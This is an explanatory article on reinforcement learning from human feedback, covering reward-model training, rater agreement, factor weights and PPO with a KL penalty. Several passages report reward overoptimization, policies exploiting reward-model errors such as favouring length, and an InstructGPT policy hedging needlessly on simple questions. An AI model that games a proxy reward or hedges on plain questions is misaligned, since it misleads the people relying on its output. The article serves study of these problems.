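# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO, and whether reward models measure the factor priorities of human raters

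## How a reward model stands in for human raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Usually, people read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

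The people who compare answers (called raters, or labelers in some papers) see only part of this process. The reward model takes their place for the rest, and its scores may or may not reflect their reasons for preferring one answer to another.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the three-token answer has a probability of 0.18. The model therefore gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability. In reinforcement learning, a rule that does this is called a policy, and training the policy means changing those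 probabilities.

Developers first set the probabilities by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. This teaches it to continue text plausibly, which is a different skill from answering well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained this way. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, like those in an exam, without saying which was correct.

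When people can write down a formula for a good answer, they can train a model to score highly on it. A program can learn to play a video game, for example, using the game's score. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes ordinary tasks, such as scrambling an egg or cleaning a table, where anyone can recognize success but nobody knows how to express it in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

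The quality of a plain-language answer is hard to capture in a formula. Summarization researchers long relied on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the judgments of human raters. On pairs of summaries from conventionally trained models, ROUGE matched the raters' choice about 57% of the time. On pairs from the paper's own, better model, it matched about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that such formulas can reward behavior that usually accompanies the goal but has no value in itself, so a system can learn the behavior without achieving the goal.

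### The three stages of training

RLHF replaces the formula with a learned score. Most developers follow the sequence of steps from Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 in this case), and the language model learns to imitate them. This teaches the model to respond in the manner of an assistant, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good answers are expensive to write, and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example to copy. Most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

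Raters compare several answers to the same prompt, and their choices become the training data for the reward model. Developers usually build this model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a number, which serves as the answer's score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two answers' scores determines how likely a rater is to prefer one of them.

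The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and writes answers to prompts that have no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the policy in limited steps to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty lowers the reward more as the policy's probabilities move further from those of the reference policy, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model.

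Some newer methods leave out part of this sequence. Direct preference optimization, for instance, trains the policy on the human comparisons without a separate reward model.

### From video games to assistants

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed learning a task from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The name RLHF appeared about ten years later. Four papers then brought the method to its present form.

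Christiano and colleagues successfully trained a reward model on human comparisons using deep neural networks. Their raters compared one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. The clips covered less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the method to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They combined a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize text.

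Stiennon and colleagues improved the human data by collecting comparisons in large batches and staying in close contact with their raters. They released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a conventionally trained model ten times its size.

Ouyang and colleagues extended RLHF from one task to almost any instruction a customer might type. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

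### Why people cannot score every answer

In principle, raters could score the policy's answers directly, without a reward model. Christiano and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive", and figures from language model training support this. Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 human judgments for their summarization work, each a choice of the best of four summaries. In a single reinforcement learning run, the policy wrote 2 million summaries. At half a minute each, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them.

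The gap was narrower for InstructGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, so they read well over 100,000 answers, while the reward model scored 256,000 in a run of reinforcement learning. But the developers also used the same reward model to train policies of three sizes, without needing more human ratings. PPO changed the policy after each batch of 512 answers, so training would have had to wait for human scores at every step if raters had done the scoring.

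Most of the scores used to train the policy are for answers that no rater has read. The reward model extrapolates these scores from raters' comparisons of other answers, so they depend on what it learned from those comparisons.

### Factors, weights and priorities

Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was correct as of its last update, and advised the user to check recent sources. The second answer was more accurate, but it was also longer, more cautious and more conversational. The user preferred it, but the data do not record why.

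A factor is any nameable property of an answer that may influence preference. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses thirteen, including length, fluency, the number of facts, and the share of facts that conflict with the source text. A factor's weight is how much a judge's preference changes when that factor changes and the others stay fixed. For someone who cares about a flat's rent, daylight and distance to work, the weight of rent is how much less they like a flat when the rent goes up and everything else stays the same.

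People do not always know how much weight they give each factor. Someone looking for a flat may insist that quiet matters most, then choose one above a bar because it has a balcony. Quiet is their stated priority, but the balcony is their revealed priority, the one their choice shows. A reward model for RLHF learns from choices, so it can only pick up revealed priorities.

Written rating instructions give some idea of raters' stated priorities, or at least of the priorities researchers wanted them to adopt. These can change within one project. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

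Ziegler and colleagues told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction about copying. The trained policy for news articles copied whole sentences 98% of the time. It may have done so because copying is an easy way to be accurate, since a copied sentence is usually true. But raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary in 89% of cases. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying because it was quick. If so, those raters had been told to prioritize accuracy, but their actual priority was closer to whether they could find a summary's sentences in the article.

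### Three separate claims

It is common to say that a reward model captures human preferences, or that RLHF aligns a language model with them. Such phrases can mean any of the following:

1. The reward model predicts which answer raters will choose.
2. The reward model weights factors as raters do.
3. The policy trained on the reward model ends up with the raters' priorities.

There is good evidence that reward models predict raters' choices. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. The raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better. Because raters often disagree, "the raters' priorities" are a kind of average, in this case over about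 40 contractors who lived mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia.

A reward model that predicts a rater's choices may not give each factor the same weight as the rater does. In an invented example, a rater always chooses the more accurate of two answers and ignores length, while a reward model always scores the longer answer higher, regardless of accuracy. Both judge the same ten pairs.

| Pair | More accurate | Longer | Rater's choice | Reward model's choice | Same choice? |
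|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | Yes |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | Yes |
| 4 | B | A | B | A | No |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | Yes |
| 6 | A | A | A | A | Yes |
| 7 | B | B | B | B | Yes |
| 8 | A | B | A | B | No |
| 9 | A | A | A | A | Yes |
| 10 | B | B | B | B | Yes |

The two judges agree on 80% of the pairs, more often than the InstructGPT raters agreed with each other, even though they have no priority in common. They agree because the more accurate answer is also the longer one in eight of the ten pairs. In pairs 4 and 8, where the more accurate answer is shorter, they disagree. Counting how often the rater chose the longer answer would not help identify the rater's priorities, because the rater chose it eight times out of ten without caring about length at all.

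A similar but much milder pattern appears in Stiennon and colleagues' data. On news summaries, their larger reward model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, and raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The researchers then had raters improve summaries through small edits and checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so in 82.8% of cases, while a separate group of people preferred the edited version in 84.1%. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model favored it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, so the model gave length more weight than people did.

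A policy can learn the wrong priorities even if the reward model has the right weights. Some factors are easier to raise than others. For example, a policy can add words far more easily than it can acquire knowledge. Training also moves the policy towards answers unlike any that raters compared, and the reward model scores these less reliably. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized a policy too hard against an early reward model, the predicted quality of its summaries kept rising while people liked them less and less, which is known as overoptimization.

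Oh and colleagues found that a language model can judge text much as people do but write by other priorities, which is a further reason to consider judging and writing separately. They asked eight models both to choose between existing answers and to write answers deserving scores from 1 to 5, then compared the models' ranking of factors with people's. The highest correlation with people was 0.822 for judging but only 0.289 for writing. When GPT-4o wrote summaries meant to earn a higher score, it nearly always made them longer, whereas people's choices were associated mainly with how well a summary matched the intent and formality of the original. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not compare a reward model with the policy trained on it.

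The policy can also learn an exaggerated version of a rater priority. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. Ouyang and colleagues had told their raters to reward humility about what one knows. They suspect, though they did not test it, that the raters therefore favored answers that hedged, that the reward model learned this preference, and that the policy then learned to hedge even on simple questions.

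## Collecting comparisons and training the reward model

What a reward model can learn about raters' priorities depends on which answers raters see, what instructions they follow and how developers handle disagreement.

### Choosing prompts and answers

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers who were trying out an earlier version on OpenAI's website. The developers used at most 200 prompts from any one customer. They put all of a customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so that the test would measure how the model handled requests from new people. Raters wrote the first prompts themselves, because few users of the original GPT-3 typed instructions.

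Language models then write the answers. Stiennon and colleagues paired summaries from the current policy, the policy before reinforcement learning, various baseline models and the people who wrote the original posts. They had no systematic plan for the mix and chose what seemed best at the time.

The mix of models affects which factors vary together. If a strong model writes answers that are both longer and more accurate than a weak model's, comparisons between their answers cannot show which of the two factors raters care about.

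### Instructing raters and handling ties

Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters a list of six qualities: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and style. Qualities nearer the top were supposed to count for more, but raters had no rule for trading one against another. According to the instructions, they would learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

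Raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from Nvidia (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), had to use a different order of priorities: following the prompt's instructions first, correctness second and formatting third. They also had to search the internet when unsure about a fact.

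Some pairs are too close to call. Stiennon and colleagues let raters say they were indifferent, and left those cases out when calculating agreement. Wang and colleagues wanted raters to look harder for small differences, so they offered no tie option. Raters had to call one answer slightly better, better or much better than the other, unless neither was valid.

Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three judgments were far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs.

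Dropping close comparisons makes the labels more reliable, but it also discards evidence about factor weights. If someone cannot choose between a flat with a balcony and an otherwise identical flat without one that costs €100 less a month, the balcony is worth about €100 a month to them. If they clearly prefer the flat with the balcony, we learn only that the balcony is worth more than €100 a month to them.

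### How often raters agree

In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two raters who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time. On a subset that the researchers also judged, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest ones. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from oversights or different readings of the task, though discussion can also make people conform.

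Later datasets show broadly similar rates of agreement. For InstructGPT, the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group of raters agreed about 77% of the time. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between people. Language models that labeled the same kind of data agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

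Wang and colleagues used a different measure, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The raw judgments scored 0.489, and removing outlying judgments and unclear pairs raised the score to 0.878. The reward model learned from the filtered data, but the raw score better reflects how much people disagreed.

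A reward model can match individual raters more often than they match each other, because it can learn to predict the majority choice. If two raters agree 72% of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single rater between 72% and 83% of the time. It would be 72% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83% if the majority is the same size on every pair. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

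### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model connects the raters' choices to the reward model's scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

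Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69.

Training compares this prediction with the rater's actual choice. The loss for a pair, which training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

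If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the rater chose B, which the model gave a probability of 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17.

After each batch of pairs, the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. The loss on a pair falls as the gap widens in favor of the chosen answer, at a rate equal to the probability the model gave to the other answer. In this example, the rate is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B. Choices the model considered unlikely therefore change it most, while those it predicted with near certainty barely affect it.

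The formula also makes the strong assumption that score differences add up across comparisons. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and B scores 0.8 higher than C, A must score 1.6 higher than C, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A over C 83% of the time. The scores cannot represent a group of raters who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Because InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at once, each prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. When the developers shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together, which was also faster because the model had to read each answer only once.

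### The scalar head

Developers replace a language model's last layer with one called a scalar head. The rest of the network converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give one score. According to Liu and colleagues, the list has 4,096 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 in a 70-billion-parameter one.

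If the rest of the network stayed fixed, training the head would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a choice between two options. Its inputs would be the differences between the two answers' lists of numbers. But developers usually train the whole network, so these numbers change too.

Only differences between scores have meaning. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 predict the same choice as 1.2 and 0.4, so both pairs fit the labels equally well. After training, Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

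Raters only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also fit the labels equally well. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a recipe therefore does not show that the poem is better. Wang and colleagues found that their best reward model's scores on one benchmark ranged from −33.50 to 2.654, and warned that a score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

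Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that one response is preferred. Doubling every score in the example would widen the gap to 1.6 and raise the predicted probability that raters choose A from 69% to 83%. If raters choose A only 69% of the time, the doubled scores fit the data worse.

### Why the labels may not settle the weights

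Suppose a reward model scores answers by two factors only, length and number of facts:

score = (length weight × length) + (facts weight × number of facts)

In this invented case, raters care only about facts, but they make enough mistakes that even a perfect model could predict only 75% of their choices. The longer answer in a pair nearly always contains more facts, and the correlation between the difference in length and the difference in number of facts is 0.95.

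The table shows how often four reward models would predict the raters' choices on new pairs. The differences in length and facts are assumed to follow bell curves, and both are measured in standard deviations so that the weights are comparable. The last column shows what would happen if length and facts were unrelated.

| Length weight | Facts weight | Accuracy with correlation of 0.95 | Accuracy with no correlation |
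|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 74.6% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| −1 | 2 | 73.7% | 71.8% |

On data like the training data, a model that scores only length is 1.6 percentage points less accurate than one with the raters' true weights. A model that penalizes length does about as well. The developers might not notice the difference, because HelpSteer2-Preference has 352 validation pairs, and with a test set of that size, chance alone typically moves an accuracy of 75% by about 2.3 points.

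More data can help if the correlation between length and number of facts is not perfect. Some pairs will then contain a long answer with few facts and a short one with many, and developers can recover the right weights from enough of these pairs. But with a correlation of 0.95, they need roughly ten times as many pairs to estimate the weights as precisely as they could if length and facts varied independently. If the two factors always moved together in exact proportion, no amount of data would be enough. Liu and colleagues state the general rule that comparisons can identify only those combinations of weights that change the difference between two scores.

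A real reward model has far more than two weights. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 6,766 pairs, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its scalar head has 8,192 weights, so there are at least 1,426 independent ways to change them without altering the score difference in any training pair. Chance partly determines which of the many possible solutions training reaches. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the head's random starting values affected their results, so they trained between 3 and 10 versions of each reward model and kept the one that did best on validation data. The most accurate version may not be the one whose weights are closest to the raters'.

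### One score for people who disagree

In practice, raters have different priorities, although we have so far assumed that they differ only through mistakes. Some want short answers and others want detail, but the reward model gives each answer a single score that doesn't depend on who is judging.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the rater's identity, mood and reading of the instructions. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, ordinary Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of winning against the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the possible answers, and a reward model flexible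 enough to give each answer any score.

Suppose a question has a short, a medium and a long answer, and 60% of raters prefer the short answer, then the medium, then the long. The other 40% prefer the medium answer, then the long, then the short.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% against medium, 60% against long | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Medium | 40% against short, 100% against long | 0.70 | 0.62 |
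| Long | 40% against short, 0% against medium | 0.20 | −0.93 |

The reward model scores the medium answer highest, even though 60% of raters prefer the short one to both alternatives. It also predicts that raters will choose the medium answer over the short one 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this is a well-known weakness of Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

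The medium answer may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But it wins only because developers included the long answer in the comparisons. Without the long answer, the short answer would beat the medium one 60% to 40%. Which answers developers sample can therefore change what the same raters appear to prioritize.

Raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the majority pretended to like the long answer more than the medium one, the medium answer's Borda count would fall to 0.40, and the short answer would come first.

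Borda count also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Mentioning the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, is a slight inconvenience to wealthier students but matters a great deal to poorer ones. Suppose 80% of users are wealthy and rate an answer 10 out of 10 without the grant information and 9 with it. The other 20% rate it 2 without the information and 10 with it. The average rating is 9.2 with the information and 8.4 without it, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

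No training method can reliably fix this using comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit. The ranking is correct when disagreement behaves like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, but it can be wrong when groups differ systematically, as the students do.

The researchers also tested the effect of mixed criteria on real data. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness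 model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. The combined model's balance between the two goals matched neither set of rater instructions.

Their proposed alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the combined figure to 13.4% in the best case, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

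### Single choices and separate ratings

Raters can instead give each answer separate ratings for qualities such as correctness and length. Comparing this approach fairly with single choices is hard because most datasets contain only one kind of label. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds for the same prompts and answers. Raters scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which answer they preferred and how strongly.

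The researchers trained reward models on different parts of this data, starting each from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the reward models on *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark in which a reward model has to give the better of two answers a higher score.

| Labels used | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Which answer is better | 91.5 |
| Which answer is better, with strong preferences counting more | 92.7 |
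| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings for all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

A further adjustment raised the best score to 94.1. The type of label made little difference once the training accounted for how strongly raters preferred an answer. With 2,985 test items, the gap between 92.7 and 93.0 could easily be due to chance.

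Preferences captured distinctions that helpfulness ratings missed. They closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90, but when two answers had the same rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Separate ratings record how correct or verbose an answer is, but not how much each quality should count towards the reward, so developers who train on all five ratings must choose weights to combine them into one score. A single choice between answers reflects the rater's own weights but doesn't separate the factors. Having both kinds of label for the same answers at least lets researchers estimate which attributes go with being chosen.

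### What accuracy tests leave out

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some comparisons and counting how often it scores the chosen answer higher. This accuracy is useful for tracking progress. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Public benchmarks apply the same idea to a fixed set of answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by having reward models pick the one good answer out of four, so that guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In the paper's April 2026 version, the top model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 84.1. It scored 98.4 for recognizing answers that stay on topic and 96.7 for safety, but only 66.3 for checking precise instructions such as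 "Answer without the letter u".

One part of the benchmark, called Ties, tests the size of score differences as well as their order. Its questions, such as one asking for a color of the rainbow, have several correct answers. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without large gaps between the correct ones. The top model scored 81.2 on Ties.

Malik and colleagues concluded that high reward model accuracy is necessary but "not sufficient" for a good policy. They first tested 113 reward models by having a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. The quality of the kept answers correlated strongly with the reward models' benchmark scores (0.87). But when they used 17 reward models for PPO training, the benchmark predicted policy quality only roughly. Reward models that were well matched to the policy produced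 similarly good results with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, while some top-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best models on the original RewardBench, higher scores went with worse results after RLHF.

RewardBench 2 also mostly measures whether a reward model prefers answers that are correct or follow the instructions, not how faithfully it copies raters. The researchers labeled the answers using computer checks, language model judges and manual review. If raters tended to reward confident mistakes, a reward model that copied them faithfully would lose points.

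Even a perfect record of human choices would leave the weight raters give each factor uncertain if the factors were closely correlated. To detect a reward model that scores responses only by length, developers need test pairs in which length and the other factors favor different responses. An ordinary sample of comparisons may contain few such pairs.

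## Training the language model with PPO

Once the reward model is trained, developers use PPO to raise the policy's scores, subject to the KL penalty.

### The objective

PPO tries to maximize this quantity:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The average is over the prompts and the answers the policy writes to them. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. For an answer y to a prompt x, log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two policies give y. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over the answers the policy writes. It is 0 if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward the policy loses per unit of divergence.

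Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 1.5, β is 0.05 and the log ratio is 10. The penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which leaves a reward of 1.0. A log ratio of 10 means the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy to write this answer. In a 50-token answer, each token needs to be only about 22% more likely on average to produce that ratio.

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kinds for which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

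*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) examines the test pairs on which its reward models disagreed most with human raters. In the Chinese pairs, the reward model gave higher scores to much longer answers that often contained invented facts. In the English pairs, it gave low scores to answers that admitted a lack of information. These were extreme cases, but a policy trained without any penalty could learn to exploit such errors.

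### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, we can write it as a sum over all possible answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a new policy by multiplying each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

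r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we put this into the objective, the reference policy cancels out:

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is 0, which happens only when π equals π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) includes this derivation, though researchers had proved the result earlier.

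Developers cannot calculate π* directly because Z is a sum over every possible answer, so they use PPO to move the policy towards π* by sampling. The formula still shows how strongly the reward model's scores can affect the policy. With β at 0.05, a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by about 485 million.

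Small errors in factor weights can therefore have large effects. Suppose raters don't care about length but the reward model adds 0.01 to the score for each extra word. An answer with 50 extra words gains 0.5 points, which multiplies its odds by about 22,000 at the optimum.

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because dividing by Z cancels it. A reward model trained on comparisons has arbitrary offsets between prompts, but for this reason they do not affect the optimum. The spread of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

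### One iteration of PPO

PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished answer will eventually receive. Only the policy and the value model change during training.

At two bytes per parameter, four 7-billion-parameter networks take up 56 gigabytes of memory, and training needs considerably more. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work with openly available models. For their 6.9-billion-parameter policy, they had to move the reference policy and reward model out of GPU memory.

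In each iteration, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO treats every token as a separate decision, so each token needs its own reward. This reward includes a penalty term, −β times the log ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. These terms add up to the penalty for the whole answer. The last token also receives the reward model's score.

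Because the score arrives only at the end, PPO has to work out which tokens deserve credit for it. If the value model's prediction rises after a token, that token probably improved the answer. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses these predictions to calculate each token's advantage, or how much better things went than the value model predicted. It starts with the prediction error for each token t:

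δ_t = reward_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

V_t is the value model's prediction before the token and V_(t+1) its prediction afterwards. The advantage also includes later errors, with weights that shrink at each step:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The general formula can also discount later rewards, but Huang and colleagues did not discount them, and neither did Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Both groups set λ to 0.95.

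Take a three-token answer with a score of 1.5. The policy gave the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, while the reference policy gave them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. With β at 0.05, the advantages are:

| Token | Reward | Prediction before token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −0.07 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
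| 3 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With λ at 0, the second token gets most of the credit because the value model's prediction rose from 0.9 to 1.4 after it. This works well only if the value model is accurate. With λ at 1, each token gets credit for everything that followed, including lucky choices later in the answer. Setting λ to 0.95 is a compromise that stays close to the rewards the answer actually received.

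PPO then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. If ρ is the ratio of the two and A is the advantage, PPO maximizes the average of:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and developers often set ε to 0.2. Suppose a token has an advantage of 2 and its probability has risen by 30%, so the ratio is 1.3. Clipping reduces the token's contribution to the objective from 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 to 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and raising its probability further doesn't increase that contribution.

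If the advantage were −2, the same ratio would give −2.6, and PPO would not clip it. The token would have become more likely when it should have become less likely, so the update must still be able to lower the token's probability.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that wrote the current batch. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy throughout training.

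All the ratios equal 1 before the first update on a batch, so clipping matters only when developers update more than once on the same answers. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 answers. Ivison and colleagues normally made one update per batch of 64, so clipping would have had almost no effect.

The value model also learns from each batch, by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The updated policy then generates the next batch of answers. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, generating answers took more than 95% of the training time. Increasing the batch size to 512 prompts shortened a run from 60 hours to 12, but the policy's average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

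### Choosing beta

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much the KL penalty matters. Zheng and colleagues report that Anthropic used a β of 0.001 and found the penalty had no significant effect. In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, Zheng and colleagues used a β of 0.05 and found the penalty critical for stable training.

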